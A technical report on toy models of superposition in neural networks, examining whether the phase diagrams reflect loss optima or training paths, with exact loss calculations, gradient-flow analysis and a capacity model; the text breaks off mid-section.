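# Do toy-model superposition results describe the best solution or the path of gradient descent?

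## The toy model, its phase diagrams and the two readings

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network stand for. This would be easier if each neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but many neurons, especially in large language models, respond to several unrelated properties. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard studied this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough that they could inspect every weight.

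*Toy Models of Superposition* summarises some of its results in *phase diagrams*. A phase diagram of water has temperature and pressure on its axes and regions for ice, liquid and steam. In the diagrams of the toy networks, the axes describe the data and the task, and the regions show how a network stores a feature. These regions could follow from the best solution that exists, in which case any optimizer good enough to reach that solution would reproduce them. Or they could reflect where gradient descent, the usual training method, happens to stop.

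### The model

The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each called a *feature*. Elhage and colleagues generate the inputs artificially, setting feature i to zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a feature is active, p = 1 − S, is its *activation density*. In most of the experiments, the features are independent and share one value of S.

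The network must squeeze the n numbers through a hidden layer of only m numbers, with m < n, and then reconstruct the original list. It uses one matrix W for both steps, plus a list of biases b:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces every negative number with zero. Column i of the matrix, Wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature i. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes, there is never any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to lower the loss

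L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ, the *importance* of feature i, is a weight that the experimenter gives to that feature's squared error.

Multiplying out the matrices shows where the trouble comes from. Before the ReLU, output i equals

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference*, the error that other features cause in the reconstruction of feature i because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must have some interference.

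An example with two features in one dimension shows why that can be worth it. If W = [1, −1], the features lie in opposite directions, an arrangement called an *antipodal pair*. For the input (0.8, 0), the hidden number is 0.8, the decoder computes 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. It is also perfect for (0, 0.5). For (0.8, 0.5), the hidden number is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. The pair fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. That is a quarter of all inputs at p = 0.5 and one in ten thousand at p = 0.01. In general, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive interference, though it shrinks the signal too.

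Elhage and colleagues distinguish three fates for a feature. The network may drop it, in which case Wᵢ has a length near zero and the bias fills in the feature's average value. It may give the feature a dedicated dimension, with Wᵢ of length about 1 and perpendicular to all other columns. Or it may store the feature in a shared dimension, in superposition. To put a number on sharing they define the *feature dimensionality*

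Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. It is the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets: 1 for a dedicated dimension, ½ for each member of an antipodal pair, 0 for a dropped feature. Other work calls the fraction *feature capacity*, under a formula that looks different, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, show that the two are the same quantity.

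With two hidden dimensions, one can plot the columns as arrows in the plane. For five features of unequal importance, Elhage and colleagues found that with dense data, the two most important features got perpendicular arrows and the rest got none. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two antipodal pairs and the least important one was missing. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. A *k-gon* is a solution in two hidden dimensions whose arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon with k sides.

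### Two diagrams, each made twice

Many things change together in experiments like the one with five features, so Elhage and colleagues isolated one feature by using a model with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1. One axis of the phase diagram shows the importance of the second, "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10. The other shows the sparsity of both features, which vary together over a stated range of 1.0 to 0.01. (That range makes sense as activation density, from always active to active once in a hundred inputs, since other figures in the paper label dense data as 1 − S = 1.0.) The colour at each point combines the length of the extra feature's column with its overlap with the other column, so a reader can tell whether the extra feature is dropped, shares the dimension or has it to itself.

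The larger diagram covers three features in two dimensions and shows what happens to the third, the extra feature. There are more ways to store three features than two, and Elhage and colleagues list them by the direction in input space that W maps to zero. If that direction is (0, 0, 1), the model drops the extra feature. If it is (1, 0, 0), the model drops one of the others. If it is (0, 1, 1), then W₂ + W₃ = 0, so the extra feature forms an antipodal pair with the second one. If it is (1, 1, 0), the two ordinary features form the pair and the extra feature has a dimension of its own. The colours show only how the extra feature is stored, so a region marked "dedicated" can contain a network that uses superposition for the other two.

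Elhage and colleagues made two versions of each diagram, one calculated and one trained. For the calculated version, they listed a few natural weight settings, used formulas to work out the expected loss of each, and coloured every point by the setting with the lowest loss. For two features, the settings are W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. For the trained version, they ran gradient descent at every point and coloured the point by the resulting networks. The two versions look alike, and both have regions with sharp borders.

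That likeness is the reason to suspect that the diagrams describe the best solution, and some of the paper's wording suggests this too: "The optimal weight configuration discontinuously changes in magnitude and superposition." Elsewhere the paper describes the three fates as outcomes that occur "when we train a model", which is a claim about training. Neither the trained nor the calculated diagrams are guaranteed to show the optimum. As Shi and colleagues point out, the trained diagrams describe solutions that training reached, and the calculations compare selected candidates. The calculations therefore cannot identify a better solution that was left out of the comparison. For three features, Elhage and colleagues say they left out one candidate, the triangle in which all three features share both dimensions.

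### Valleys and basins

Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, and we plot its loss against that weight. The curve has two valleys with a hill between them, and the left valley is deeper.

The floor of the left valley is the *loss optimum*, or global minimum, because no weight gives a lower expected loss. The floor of the right valley is a *local minimum*, where every small change to the weight raises the expected loss, even though the left valley is lower. Both floors and the hilltop between them are *critical points*, where the gradient (the slope, in one dimension) is zero. With two or more weights, a critical point can also be a saddle, which is like a mountain pass, a low point along the ridge and a high point along the road that crosses it.

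Gradient descent starts at a random weight and repeatedly takes a small step downhill. It ends at the minimum on whichever side of the hilltop it started. The starting weights that lead to a minimum are its *basin of attraction*. A basin's width has no fixed relation to its depth, so the best minimum may have a narrow basin. The loss function alone determines the minima and their heights, but the basins also depend on the training rule. A rule with steps long enough to cross the hill has different basins on the same loss curve.

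As sparsity increases, the curve changes shape, and at some value the floor of the right valley drops below that of the left. The loss optimum then jumps across the hill. Training runs may still end where they did before, because both valleys remain and the hill still divides the starting points in much the same way. Training outcomes would change only as the hilltop moves or when one of the valleys disappears. Water shows a similar lag when it stays liquid a few degrees below freezing. A diagram of optima and a diagram of training outcomes can therefore contain the same regions but have borders in different places.

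### What the diagrams could be telling us

On the *optimum reading*, the colour at a point shows which kind of weights has the lowest expected loss there. If a trained network ends up with any other kind, the run has failed, and one should train again or improve the training. Elhage and colleagues seem to have had this reading in mind, since they trained several networks at each point and threw away the worst "to reduce noise".

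On the *path reading*, the colour shows where gradient descent ends up when it starts from the usual small random weights and runs with particular settings for a particular time. The end point might be a poor local minimum, or a plateau near a saddle that the run would have left with more time. Changing the starting weights or the step size may move the borders or make a region disappear.

A third position, which could be called the *selection reading*, lies between these two. The loss function determines the set of local minima, and any method that only moves downhill must end at one of them if it runs long enough and does not stall at a saddle. The training procedure determines which minimum is reached and how often. On this view, antipodal pairs and pentagons would appear under many optimizers because they are features of the loss landscape, while the borders between them in the phase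 diagram would depend on the procedure. Different *seeds* (a seed is one training run with its own random starting weights and data order) could give different solutions at the same point of the diagram.

The three readings agree in the parts of the phase diagram where the loss has a single valley. They differ where it has several, presumably most of all near the borders between phases, where the competing solutions have nearly equal loss.

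Even on the optimum reading, "would hold for any optimizer" covers only optimizers that reach the optimum of the same problem. A penalty on large weights changes the loss, separate matrices for encoding and decoding change the architecture, and correlated features or a fixed set of a thousand examples in place of an endless supply change the data. If an experiment alters one of these and gets a different diagram, it has found the optimum of another problem, which doesn't contradict the optimum reading. Different optimizers also don't have to return the same matrix. Rotating the whole hidden layer leaves every output unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues observe, so the comparison should be between values of WᵀW, the table of lengths and overlaps.

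### Three things called a phase change

Papers on the toy model use "phase change" and "phase transition" for three different events, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Sparsity or importance varies across the phase diagrams. Each point is a separate problem with its own finished solution, and a phase change is a jump in the solution between neighbouring points. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean "discontinuous change" in general, not the stricter notion from physics, which requires an infinitely large system. In the calculated diagram, they confirmed that the change is first-order, because the loss formulas of two candidate solutions cross and the lowest available loss therefore has a kink at the border.

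A second kind of transition happens within a single training run, while sparsity and importance stay fixed. The loss plateaus, then drops suddenly as the columns of W rearrange. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls these dynamical transitions and defines them as moves from near one critical point to near another.

The same paper also treats a third kind, in which the number of data points grows. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, where one computes a probability distribution over all possible weights, given the data, instead of training a network. Simple solutions are more probable when there is little data, even if they fit badly, but complicated solutions that fit well become more probable as data is added. The region around a critical point with loss L gets a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where n is now the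 number of data points, and the region with the lowest score is the most probable. Here λ measures complexity, roughly by how many directions in weight space the solution fixes. For six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active per input, Chen and colleagues give the pentagon a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Their theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 data points, and they saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the distribution.

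Chen and colleagues write that transitions in training and transitions in sample size are not necessarily related. They give the pentagon-to-hexagon switch as an example, since it never appeared in their training runs. They conjecture that transitions seen in training have a Bayesian counterpart, and they offer supporting cases. They explicitly leave aside transitions that occur as a parameter of the data distribution varies. Sparsity is such a parameter, so their results bear on the phase diagrams only indirectly, through the critical points they catalogue.

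### The linear model, where the path hardly matters

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, x′ = WᵀWx + b. It is a good baseline because the two readings coincide in this model.

A linear network of this kind performs principal component analysis, which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the error of a linear network has a unique minimum, the projection onto the leading principal directions, and that all other critical points are saddles. The minimum is unique up to equivalent ways of writing the same projection. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes that using one matrix for both encoding and decoding does not increase the minimum error. Chen and colleagues also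 describe the toy model without its ReLU as having one global minimum and a hierarchy of saddles.

Superposition never pays here. For the linear model the loss has roughly the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

in which the first sum rewards representing a feature and the second charges for interference, whether positive or negative. The trained linear models of Elhage and colleagues always kept the m most important features, each in its own dimension, at every sparsity. A phase diagram for two features in one dimension would be dull: the extra feature gets the dimension if its importance is above 1 and nothing if it is below, and sparsity makes no difference.

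The path still determines how the hidden layer is rotated and how long training takes. Baldi warned that the many saddles could slow simple gradient descent, and that those with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. If two features are exactly equal in importance, the starting point breaks the tie. But a long enough run does not end at a worse kind of solution.

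The one known exception arises when the data do not vary at all along some directions. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that a linear network with tied weights can then have local minima that are not global, and that training from large starting weights can get stuck in them. Every feature varies in the toy model, so the exception should not apply to the expected loss. It could matter for a small fixed sample of very sparse data, in which some feature might never be active.

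The guarantee no longer holds once the ReLU is added. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved this for a related class of networks, those with a single output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units. If the data points are distinct and a linear function cannot fit them perfectly, such a network always has infinitely many local minima that are not global. The proof constructs these minima by choosing weights that give the best linear fit and keep the input to every ReLU positive. The ReLU then changes nothing, so the network behaves like a linear one and no small adjustment improves the fit, although other weights that use the bend in the ReLU do better. The theorem does not cover the toy model, which has its ReLU at the output and shares one matrix between encoder and decoder, but the mechanism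 carries over in at least a stripped-down case.

Take two equally important features in one dimension, with weights a and w. Hold the biases at zero, and count only inputs in which exactly one feature is active, with value 1. Without the ReLU, the loss is

(1 − a²)² + (1 − w²)² + 2a²w² = 1 + (1 − a² − w²)²

so the best possible loss is 1, and every point on the circle a² + w² = 1 attains it. With the ReLU, the loss is exactly the same wherever a and w have the same sign. Where the signs differ, the interference term 2a²w² disappears, and the antipodal pair a = 1, w = −1 brings the loss down to 0. The same-sign parts of the circle are still there, now as local minima with a loss of 1. Gradient descent with small steps goes to the circle if the two starting weights have the same sign and to the antipodal pair if they do not. With random starting signs that is a coin toss.

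The full model is more complicated and may be easier to optimize. When the biases can also change, a slightly negative bias creates a path of decreasing loss from the middle of the same-sign arc, and inputs with both features active change the loss further.

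## Exact loss calculations for two features in one dimension

With two features, one hidden dimension and no bias, the toy model has only two weights, so its expected loss is a surface over a plane. In this smallest case, we can find the lowest point of the surface with ordinary algebra and make a first check on whether gradient descent would reach it.

Write W = [a, w]. The two outputs are

x′₁ = ReLU(a²x₁ + awx₂)

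x′₂ = ReLU(awx₁ + w²x₂)

The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. An active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and mean square 1/3. Since each feature is active with probability p, the average of xᵢ² over all inputs is p/3.

### Three candidates

With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces the first feature exactly and always outputs zero for the second. The loss is the second feature's importance times its mean square, Ip/3. With W = [0, 1], the network drops the first feature instead, and the loss is p/3.

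The antipodal pair W = [1, −1] makes errors only when both features are active, and each output is then too low by the smaller input. The smaller of two uniform numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its mean square is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

The pair therefore beats W = [1, 0] when p < 2I/(1 + I), and it beats W = [0, 1] when p < 2/(1 + I). It has the lowest loss of the three when

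p < 2·min(1, I)/(1 + I)

For I = 0.1, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss only when p < 0.18, meaning each feature is zero on more than 82% of inputs. The limit rises to 0.67 for I = 0.5 and to 1 for I = 1, so two equally important features should share the dimension at any sparsity. Above I = 1 the limit falls again, reaching 0.18 at I = 10. On a logarithmic importance axis, the antipodal region is a symmetric peak, with W = [1, 0] on its left and W = [0, 1] on its right. All three regions meet at I = 1, p = 1.

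The position of these borders depends on how large features are when active, as well as how often they are active. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1. If both are on, the hidden number is 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs 0 for both. The pair then has an expected loss of 2p², against p for a dedicated dimension, so the border is at p = 1/2 instead of p = 1, where it is for uniform features. The pair does better with uniform features because, when both are active, the error in each output is only the smaller of the two values.

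The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds W = [0, 0] to the list in a computer-algebra version of the calculation. Its loss is p(1 + I)/3, higher than that of either dedicated setting, so it can have the lowest loss only if the loss also includes a penalty on large weights. The post adds such a penalty, which is twice as large for [1, −1] as for [1, 0], and very sparse features are then not represented.

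### Why the border is sharp

For fixed I < 1, the loss of W = [1, 0] as a function of p is a straight line with slope I/3. The loss of the antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], is a parabola that starts below the line and crosses it at p = 2I/(1 + I), where the parabola's slope is 2I/3. The lowest loss therefore follows the parabola up to the crossing and the line after it. This loss is continuous, but its slope halves at the crossing. The best weights also switch there, jumping from [1, −1] to [1, 0] without taking intermediate values.

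This first-order change follows from the loss calculations alone, without training a model. If training finds the optimum, we would expect a diagram of trained models to show a sharp border too. But a sharp border doesn't prove that training finds the optimum, because a border between two basins of attraction can also be sharp.

The kink also depends on which candidates are compared. Adding a candidate can lower the lowest-loss curve but never raise it. If the new candidate has lower loss than both of the others near the point where their curves cross, the optimal loss has no kink at that point.

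### The solution that was not on the list

In a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, calculated the exact expected loss for every pair of weights, rather than for a list of selected pairs. He left out the bias. To make the integral manageable, he treated the inputs separately according to which features are zero. He also replaced the ReLU with a restriction on the region of integration, because a ReLU contributes nothing where its argument is negative.

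Many of the resulting surfaces have minima that resemble the three candidates. But when the data are dense and both features are important, McGrath found a minimum at a = w ≈ 1/√2, which he calls the "confused feature" regime. The two features point in the same direction, so the network cannot distinguish them.

Its loss is easy to derive. Both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two inputs, so both errors have size |x₁ − x₂|/2. The mean of (x₁ − x₂)² is p/3 + p/3 − 2(p/2)² = 2p/3 − p²/2. A quarter of that, weighted by the total importance, is

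(1 + I)(p/6 − p²/8)

If both features are nearly always active, guessing their average reconstructs them much better than outputting zero for one of them, although it is a poor way to store information. At p = 1, the confused solution beats both dedicated settings whenever I is between 1/7 and 7.

For I = 1 the comparison with the antipodal pair can be made exact. The weights [1, −1] are not quite the best antipodal weights, since both outputs are too low whenever both features are active, and somewhat longer columns make up for part of this. With squared length v for each column, the loss is

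2p·[S(1 − v)²/3 + p(1/3 − v/4 + v²/12)]

The first term is the overshoot on inputs with one active feature, and the second is the error on inputs with two. The minimum is at v = (3 + 5S)/(2 + 6S), which is 1 for extremely sparse data and 1.5 for fully dense data. Substituting it gives a loss of 2p/3 − p(3 + 5S)²/(24(1 + 3S)). The loss of the confused solution at I = 1 can be written as p(1 + 3S)/12. The two are equal when

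(14 − 6S)(1 + 3S) = (3 + 5S)²

which simplifies to 43S² − 6S − 5 = 0, with the solution S = (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418.

Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, a set of slides for a short conference talk, reached the same rescaled weights and the same crossover. (The slides also list a crossover at S = 0, but there the two losses are 0.083 and 0.292. The second root should presumably be S = 1, where no feature is ever active and every loss is zero.)

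The table gives the losses for two equally important features without a bias.

| Activation density p | Dedicated, [1, 0] | Antipodal, [1, −1] | Antipodal, rescaled | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.00333 | 0.00332 | 0.0308 |

Among the three candidates, the antipodal pair had the lowest loss for every p below 1. On the full surface, it has the lowest loss only for p below 0.58. Most of this difference comes from the candidate missing from the three-way comparison, since without the rescaling the border would still be at 4/7, or about 0.57. The change at the border is still first-order. As p rises through 0.58, the slope of the lowest loss drops from about 0.36 to about 0.04, and the best weights jump from opposite signs to equal signs.

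### Where the best weights slide and where they jump

The best weights jump at every border on the three-candidate map, but McGrath reports that some minima on the full loss surface move smoothly as sparsity changes. He thinks this explains why the trained diagram looks blurry around the triple point, where the three regions meet.

Suppose the second weight in W = [1, 0] is raised from 0 to a small positive value w. On inputs with both features active, the second output rises from 0 to about wx₁, which is closer to its target, and the loss falls in proportion to w. The loss on other inputs grows only in proportion to w². So without a bias, W = [1, 0] is not a minimum for any I above zero, and the minimum always includes a little of the second feature.

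How much the same-sign minimum mixes the two features depends on sparsity and importance. In a numerical minimisation done for this report, the minimum at I = 0.5 and p = 0.2 is near [0.98, 0.15], which most people would call a dedicated dimension. At I = 0.5 and p = 0.8 it is near [0.78, 0.60], with a loss of 0.077, compared with 0.133 for [1, 0]. At I = 1 it is exactly [0.71, 0.71]. The "dedicated" and "confused" solutions are therefore two ends of a single valley, and the minimum moves gradually between them. The antipodal pair is in a different valley, separated from this one by a ridge, and McGrath likewise found that the change from antipodal to confused appears to be discontinuous.

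For some combinations of sparsity and importance, McGrath's surfaces have both minima at once, counting W and −W as the same solution. For I = 1, Gerraty calculated the curvature at both and found it positive in every direction at every sparsity, so the two minima always coexist. The crossover at S = 0.418 changes only which of them is lower.

A network can therefore get stuck in a local minimum instead of reaching the global one. McGrath adds that near a phase transition, the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction than the local minima. This is the first evidence in the exact calculations against reading toy-model results as descriptions of only the best solution, and it comes from the shape of the loss surface, without any training run.

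### Starting with equal signs

For I = 1 without a bias, one can work out how often training would go wrong by following the path of *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The derivation in this subsection was done for this report and does not come from a published source.

Suppose both weights start small and positive. All inputs are zero or positive, so neither output can be negative before the ReLU, and the ReLU does nothing. The model is linear for as long as the signs stay equal. Describe the weights by their length r and angle θ, with a = r cos θ and w = r sin θ. The loss becomes

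L = p/3 − (p²/4) sin 2θ + (1 − r²)²·[p/3 + (p²/4) sin 2θ]

and gradient flow obeys

dr/dt = 4r(1 − r²)·[p/3 + (p²/4) sin 2θ]

dθ/dt = (p²/2)(2 − r²) cos 2θ

For r below 1, the first expression is positive, so the length grows towards 1 and never passes it. The second expression is positive for angles below 45° and negative for angles between 45° and 90°, so the angle always moves towards 45°. Every such run therefore ends at the confused solution, r = 1 and θ = 45°, at any sparsity. If both weights start negative, the run ends at the mirror image of this solution.

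Two checks support the derivation. At the end point, the formula gives curvatures of p² along the arc and 8p/3 + 2p² along the radius, which match those on Gerraty's slides. The result also fits what is known about linear networks. A linear model without a bias keeps the direction with the largest mean square, measured from zero rather than from the average of the data. For two independent features that are never negative, that direction is (1, 1), because both tend to be positive at once.

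At p = 0.1, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss, 0.0033. A network that starts with two small weights of the same sign ends at 0.0308, more than nine times as high. With random starting signs, at least half of runs end this way. Training longer or taking smaller steps would not help.

When data is very sparse, the angle settles much more slowly than the length, because its rate is proportional to p² while the length's is proportional to p. At p = 0.01 the length settles about 270 times as fast. A training run of ordinary duration would probably stop somewhere on the arc a² + w² = 1, close to its starting angle. This would be hard to detect from the loss, which varies by less than 1% along the whole same-sign arc. The network might then appear to have learned a dimension dedicated to one feature, or to one feature with a little of the other mixed in, when training had not yet converged.

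### Starting with opposite signs

Gradient descent can miss the antipodal pair even when the weights start with opposite signs. While the weights are small, all outputs are far too low, and the loss falls fastest in the direction that most raises the outputs where the targets are high. When only one feature is active, the relative sign of the weights does not affect how much the outputs rise. When both are active, equal signs are better because each feature adds to the other's output. The early gradient therefore turns the weights towards equal signs, even at sparsities where the antipodal pair will eventually have the lower loss.

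This turning happens at a rate proportional to p², while the weights grow at a rate roughly proportional to p, so with sparser data the weights turn less for the same amount of growth. Suppose w starts with the opposite sign to a and half its size. By the author's estimate, which holds while the weights are small, w changes sign by the time a has grown about sixfold if p = 0.5, but a would have to grow about 15,000-fold if p = 0.1. With starting weights around 0.05, the run with p = 0.5 would end at the confused solution, and the run with p = 0.1 would keep its opposite signs through the early phase.

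This is a concrete case of McGrath's point about basins. At p = 0.5, the antipodal pair is the optimum, with a loss of 0.081 against 0.104 for the confused solution. But when the starting weights are small, all runs that start with equal signs and some that start with opposite signs go to the confused solution, so only a minority reach the optimum. If the starting weights are very small, the early turning lasts longer and even fewer runs reach the antipodal pair.

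An early pull of this kind does not always trap the network. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a network with two ReLU neurons learns to imitate another network of the same form, using gradient flow from small initial weights. There too, the strongest signal comes from the sum of the two target directions, so the neurons first collapse towards a common direction and then split. The paper proves that, when the target directions are at most 90° apart, every critical point with both neurons nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle, so the neurons cannot stay collapsed permanently. The toy model without a bias can stay stuck in the confused solution because that solution is a local minimum.

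The selection reading fits this simplified model best. The loss function determines the two minima and the sparsity at which the global minimum switches from one to the other, while the starting weights determine which one a training run reaches. On the line I = 1, a diagram of optima would show the antipodal pair everywhere below p = 0.58, whereas a diagram of single training runs would show a mixture of the two minima, in proportions that depend on how the starting weights are drawn.

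### What a bias changes

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained for their phase diagrams has a bias, and that removes much of the trouble. Once the bias supplies the mean of a dropped feature, p/2, the remaining error is the variance, so the cost of dropping the second feature falls from Ip/3 to

I(p/3 − p²/4)

The confused solution gains nothing comparable. Its errors, (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2, already average zero, so adding a constant to the outputs only increases the loss. Its loss is (1 + I)/2 times (p/3 − p²/4), while the better of the two dedicated settings has a loss of min(1, I) times the same quantity. The confused solution is therefore worse for every I except 1, where the two tie.

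This is because the confused solution substitutes for a bias. A bias lets the network supply the average directly, but without one, the network can only make the second output nonzero by letting the first feature leak into it. The problem would not arise if the features averaged zero. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) leaves out the bias for a model whose inputs are symmetric around zero and whose activation function is an odd power, which treats positive and negative values alike.

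At I = 1, despite the tie, the confused solution is not a local minimum. The weights can move slightly along the arc a² + w² = 1, with the biases adjusted so that both errors still average zero. In a linear model, this would not change the loss, because two equally important independent features vary equally in every direction. But one bias becomes slightly negative. When no feature is active, the corresponding output would then be slightly below zero, but the ReLU raises it to zero, the correct value. This lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move away from the confused solution.

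The bias also weakens the early pull towards equal signs. If the weights start very small, the biases approach the features' means before the weights have grown much. Both outputs are then positive whatever the signs of the weights, so the model is linear in all four quadrants, and at I = 1 no angle is better than another. The final angle depends on what happens once the interference is large enough for the ReLU to act. This algebra does not determine whether a same-sign start then reaches the antipodal pair or gets stuck at some other minimum, so that has to be checked in trained networks.

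The border of the antipodal region moves too. Because dropping a feature is now cheaper, the pair [1, −1] beats a dedicated dimension for I ≤ 1 only when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

This limit is 0.16 instead of 0.18 at I = 0.1, and 0.57 instead of 1 at I = 1. These borders are approximate, because the antipodal pair could also lower its loss slightly with its own scale and bias, and weights near the dedicated setting could have a slightly lower loss too. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about their on/off example, where predicting the mean of a dropped feature gives a lower loss than predicting zero. With that change, the dedicated setting has a loss of p(1 − p), and the border moves from 1/2 to 1/3.

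McGrath's discovery is therefore easier to reconcile with the original diagrams than it first appears. The confused region is real in the model he solved, but it should not be expected in a diagram of networks with well-trained biases. Comparing a calculated diagram with a trained one requires that both include the bias or both omit it, because that choice alone causes the largest disagreement on the line I = 1.

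### Three features in two dimensions

The larger diagram has two ordinary features with importance 1 and an extra feature with importance I. In each of the four arrangements that Elhage and colleagues compared, the columns split into groups at right angles. Features in different groups do not interfere, so each total loss is a sum of losses from the smaller case. The triangle needs a separate calculation, which is original to this report. The table assumes columns of length 1 (or 0 for a dropped feature) and no bias.

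| Direction that W ignores | Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | Extra feature dropped | Ip/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | One ordinary feature dropped | p/3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Extra feature paired with an ordinary one | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Ordinary features paired, extra one dedicated | p²/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Triangle of all three (left out of the original comparison) | p²(2 + I)(3 + p)/24 |

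Among the original four, the best solution for I < 1 drops the extra feature when p > 2I/(1 + I) and otherwise pairs it with an ordinary feature, as in the smaller case. For I > 1, the best solution gives the extra feature its own dimension and has the two ordinary features share one. Dropping an ordinary feature is never best for p < 1, because pairing it with the other ordinary feature gives a loss of p²/3 instead of p/3. Adding a bias makes dropping an ordinary feature the best choice when I > 1 and p > 4/7.

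The triangle looks like the more serious omission. Elhage and colleagues describe an equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. It does have the least total overlap, measured as the sum of squared overlaps between columns of length 1. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on this sum, which is 1.5 for three columns in two dimensions. The triangle reaches that bound, while an antipodal pair with a third column at right angles has a sum of 2.

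Ranking them by expected loss reverses the order. In the triangle, each pair of columns has an overlap of −1/2. If features 1 and 2 are active, the first output falls short by the smaller of x₂/2 and x₁, and the mean square of that shortfall is 1/16. Each of the three possible pairs affects two features, so for sparse data the loss is about 6p²/16, or 0.375p². The antipodal pair with a dedicated third feature has a loss of 0.333p². Interference can't push an output below zero, which limits the error from a complete overlap, so concentrating all the interference in one pair gives a lower loss than spreading a moderate amount over three. With exactly one active feature per input, the setting in which Chen and colleagues calculate the losses of polygons, both arrangements have zero loss.

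Among the losses in the table, the triangle's is not the lowest at any combination of I and p, so leaving it out did not change the calculated diagram. The formulas do not rule out a stretched triangle with unequal columns doing better. For dense data, the more important omission from the list is again the confused arrangement, in which W ignores (1, −1, 0), so the two ordinary features share one direction and the extra feature has the other dimension to itself. Without a bias, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, which at I = 1 is lower than every loss in the table once p is above 4/7. With a bias, it only ties with dropping one of the ordinary features.

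## A simplified model whose optimum can be solved

The exact calculations for two features already needed care, and the comparison for three features relied on a list of arrangements that might have omitted the best one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, avoided these problems by replacing the ReLU with a square and giving the network a different task. These changes make the loss simple enough to minimise over all possible weight matrices, for any number of features and dimensions. They derived their phase diagram from that minimum without any training, so it is the clearest example of what the optimum reading claims about the original diagrams.

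### Capacity as a budget

The argument treats the hidden layer as a budget of m dimensions and asks how best to divide it. The share that feature i gets is its *feature capacity*,

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

which is the feature dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues with top and bottom multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖².

In an antipodal pair of unit-length columns, each column has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, each column has overlaps of −1/2 with the other two, so C = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The pair uses one dimension in total and the triangle uses two.

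The capacities sum to at most m. Row i of WᵀW lists the overlaps of feature i with every feature, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between that row and the i-th coordinate axis. Since WᵀW has rank at most m, all its rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The vector in that subspace closest in angle to the i-th axis is the projection of the axis's unit vector, and its squared cosine with the axis equals the projection's squared length. Cᵢ is therefore at most that squared length. Over all n axes, the squared lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

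Some arrangements use less capacity than the dimensions allow. For example, two unit columns at 45° in a plane have capacity 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3 out of a possible 2.

Capacity does not depend on the signs of the overlaps, because the formula squares them. W = [1, −1] and W = [1, 1] both give each feature a capacity of 1/2, but a ReLU network can distinguish the two features only with W = [1, −1].

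### A loss with one term per feature

The network of Scherlis and colleagues does not reconstruct its input. It has to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

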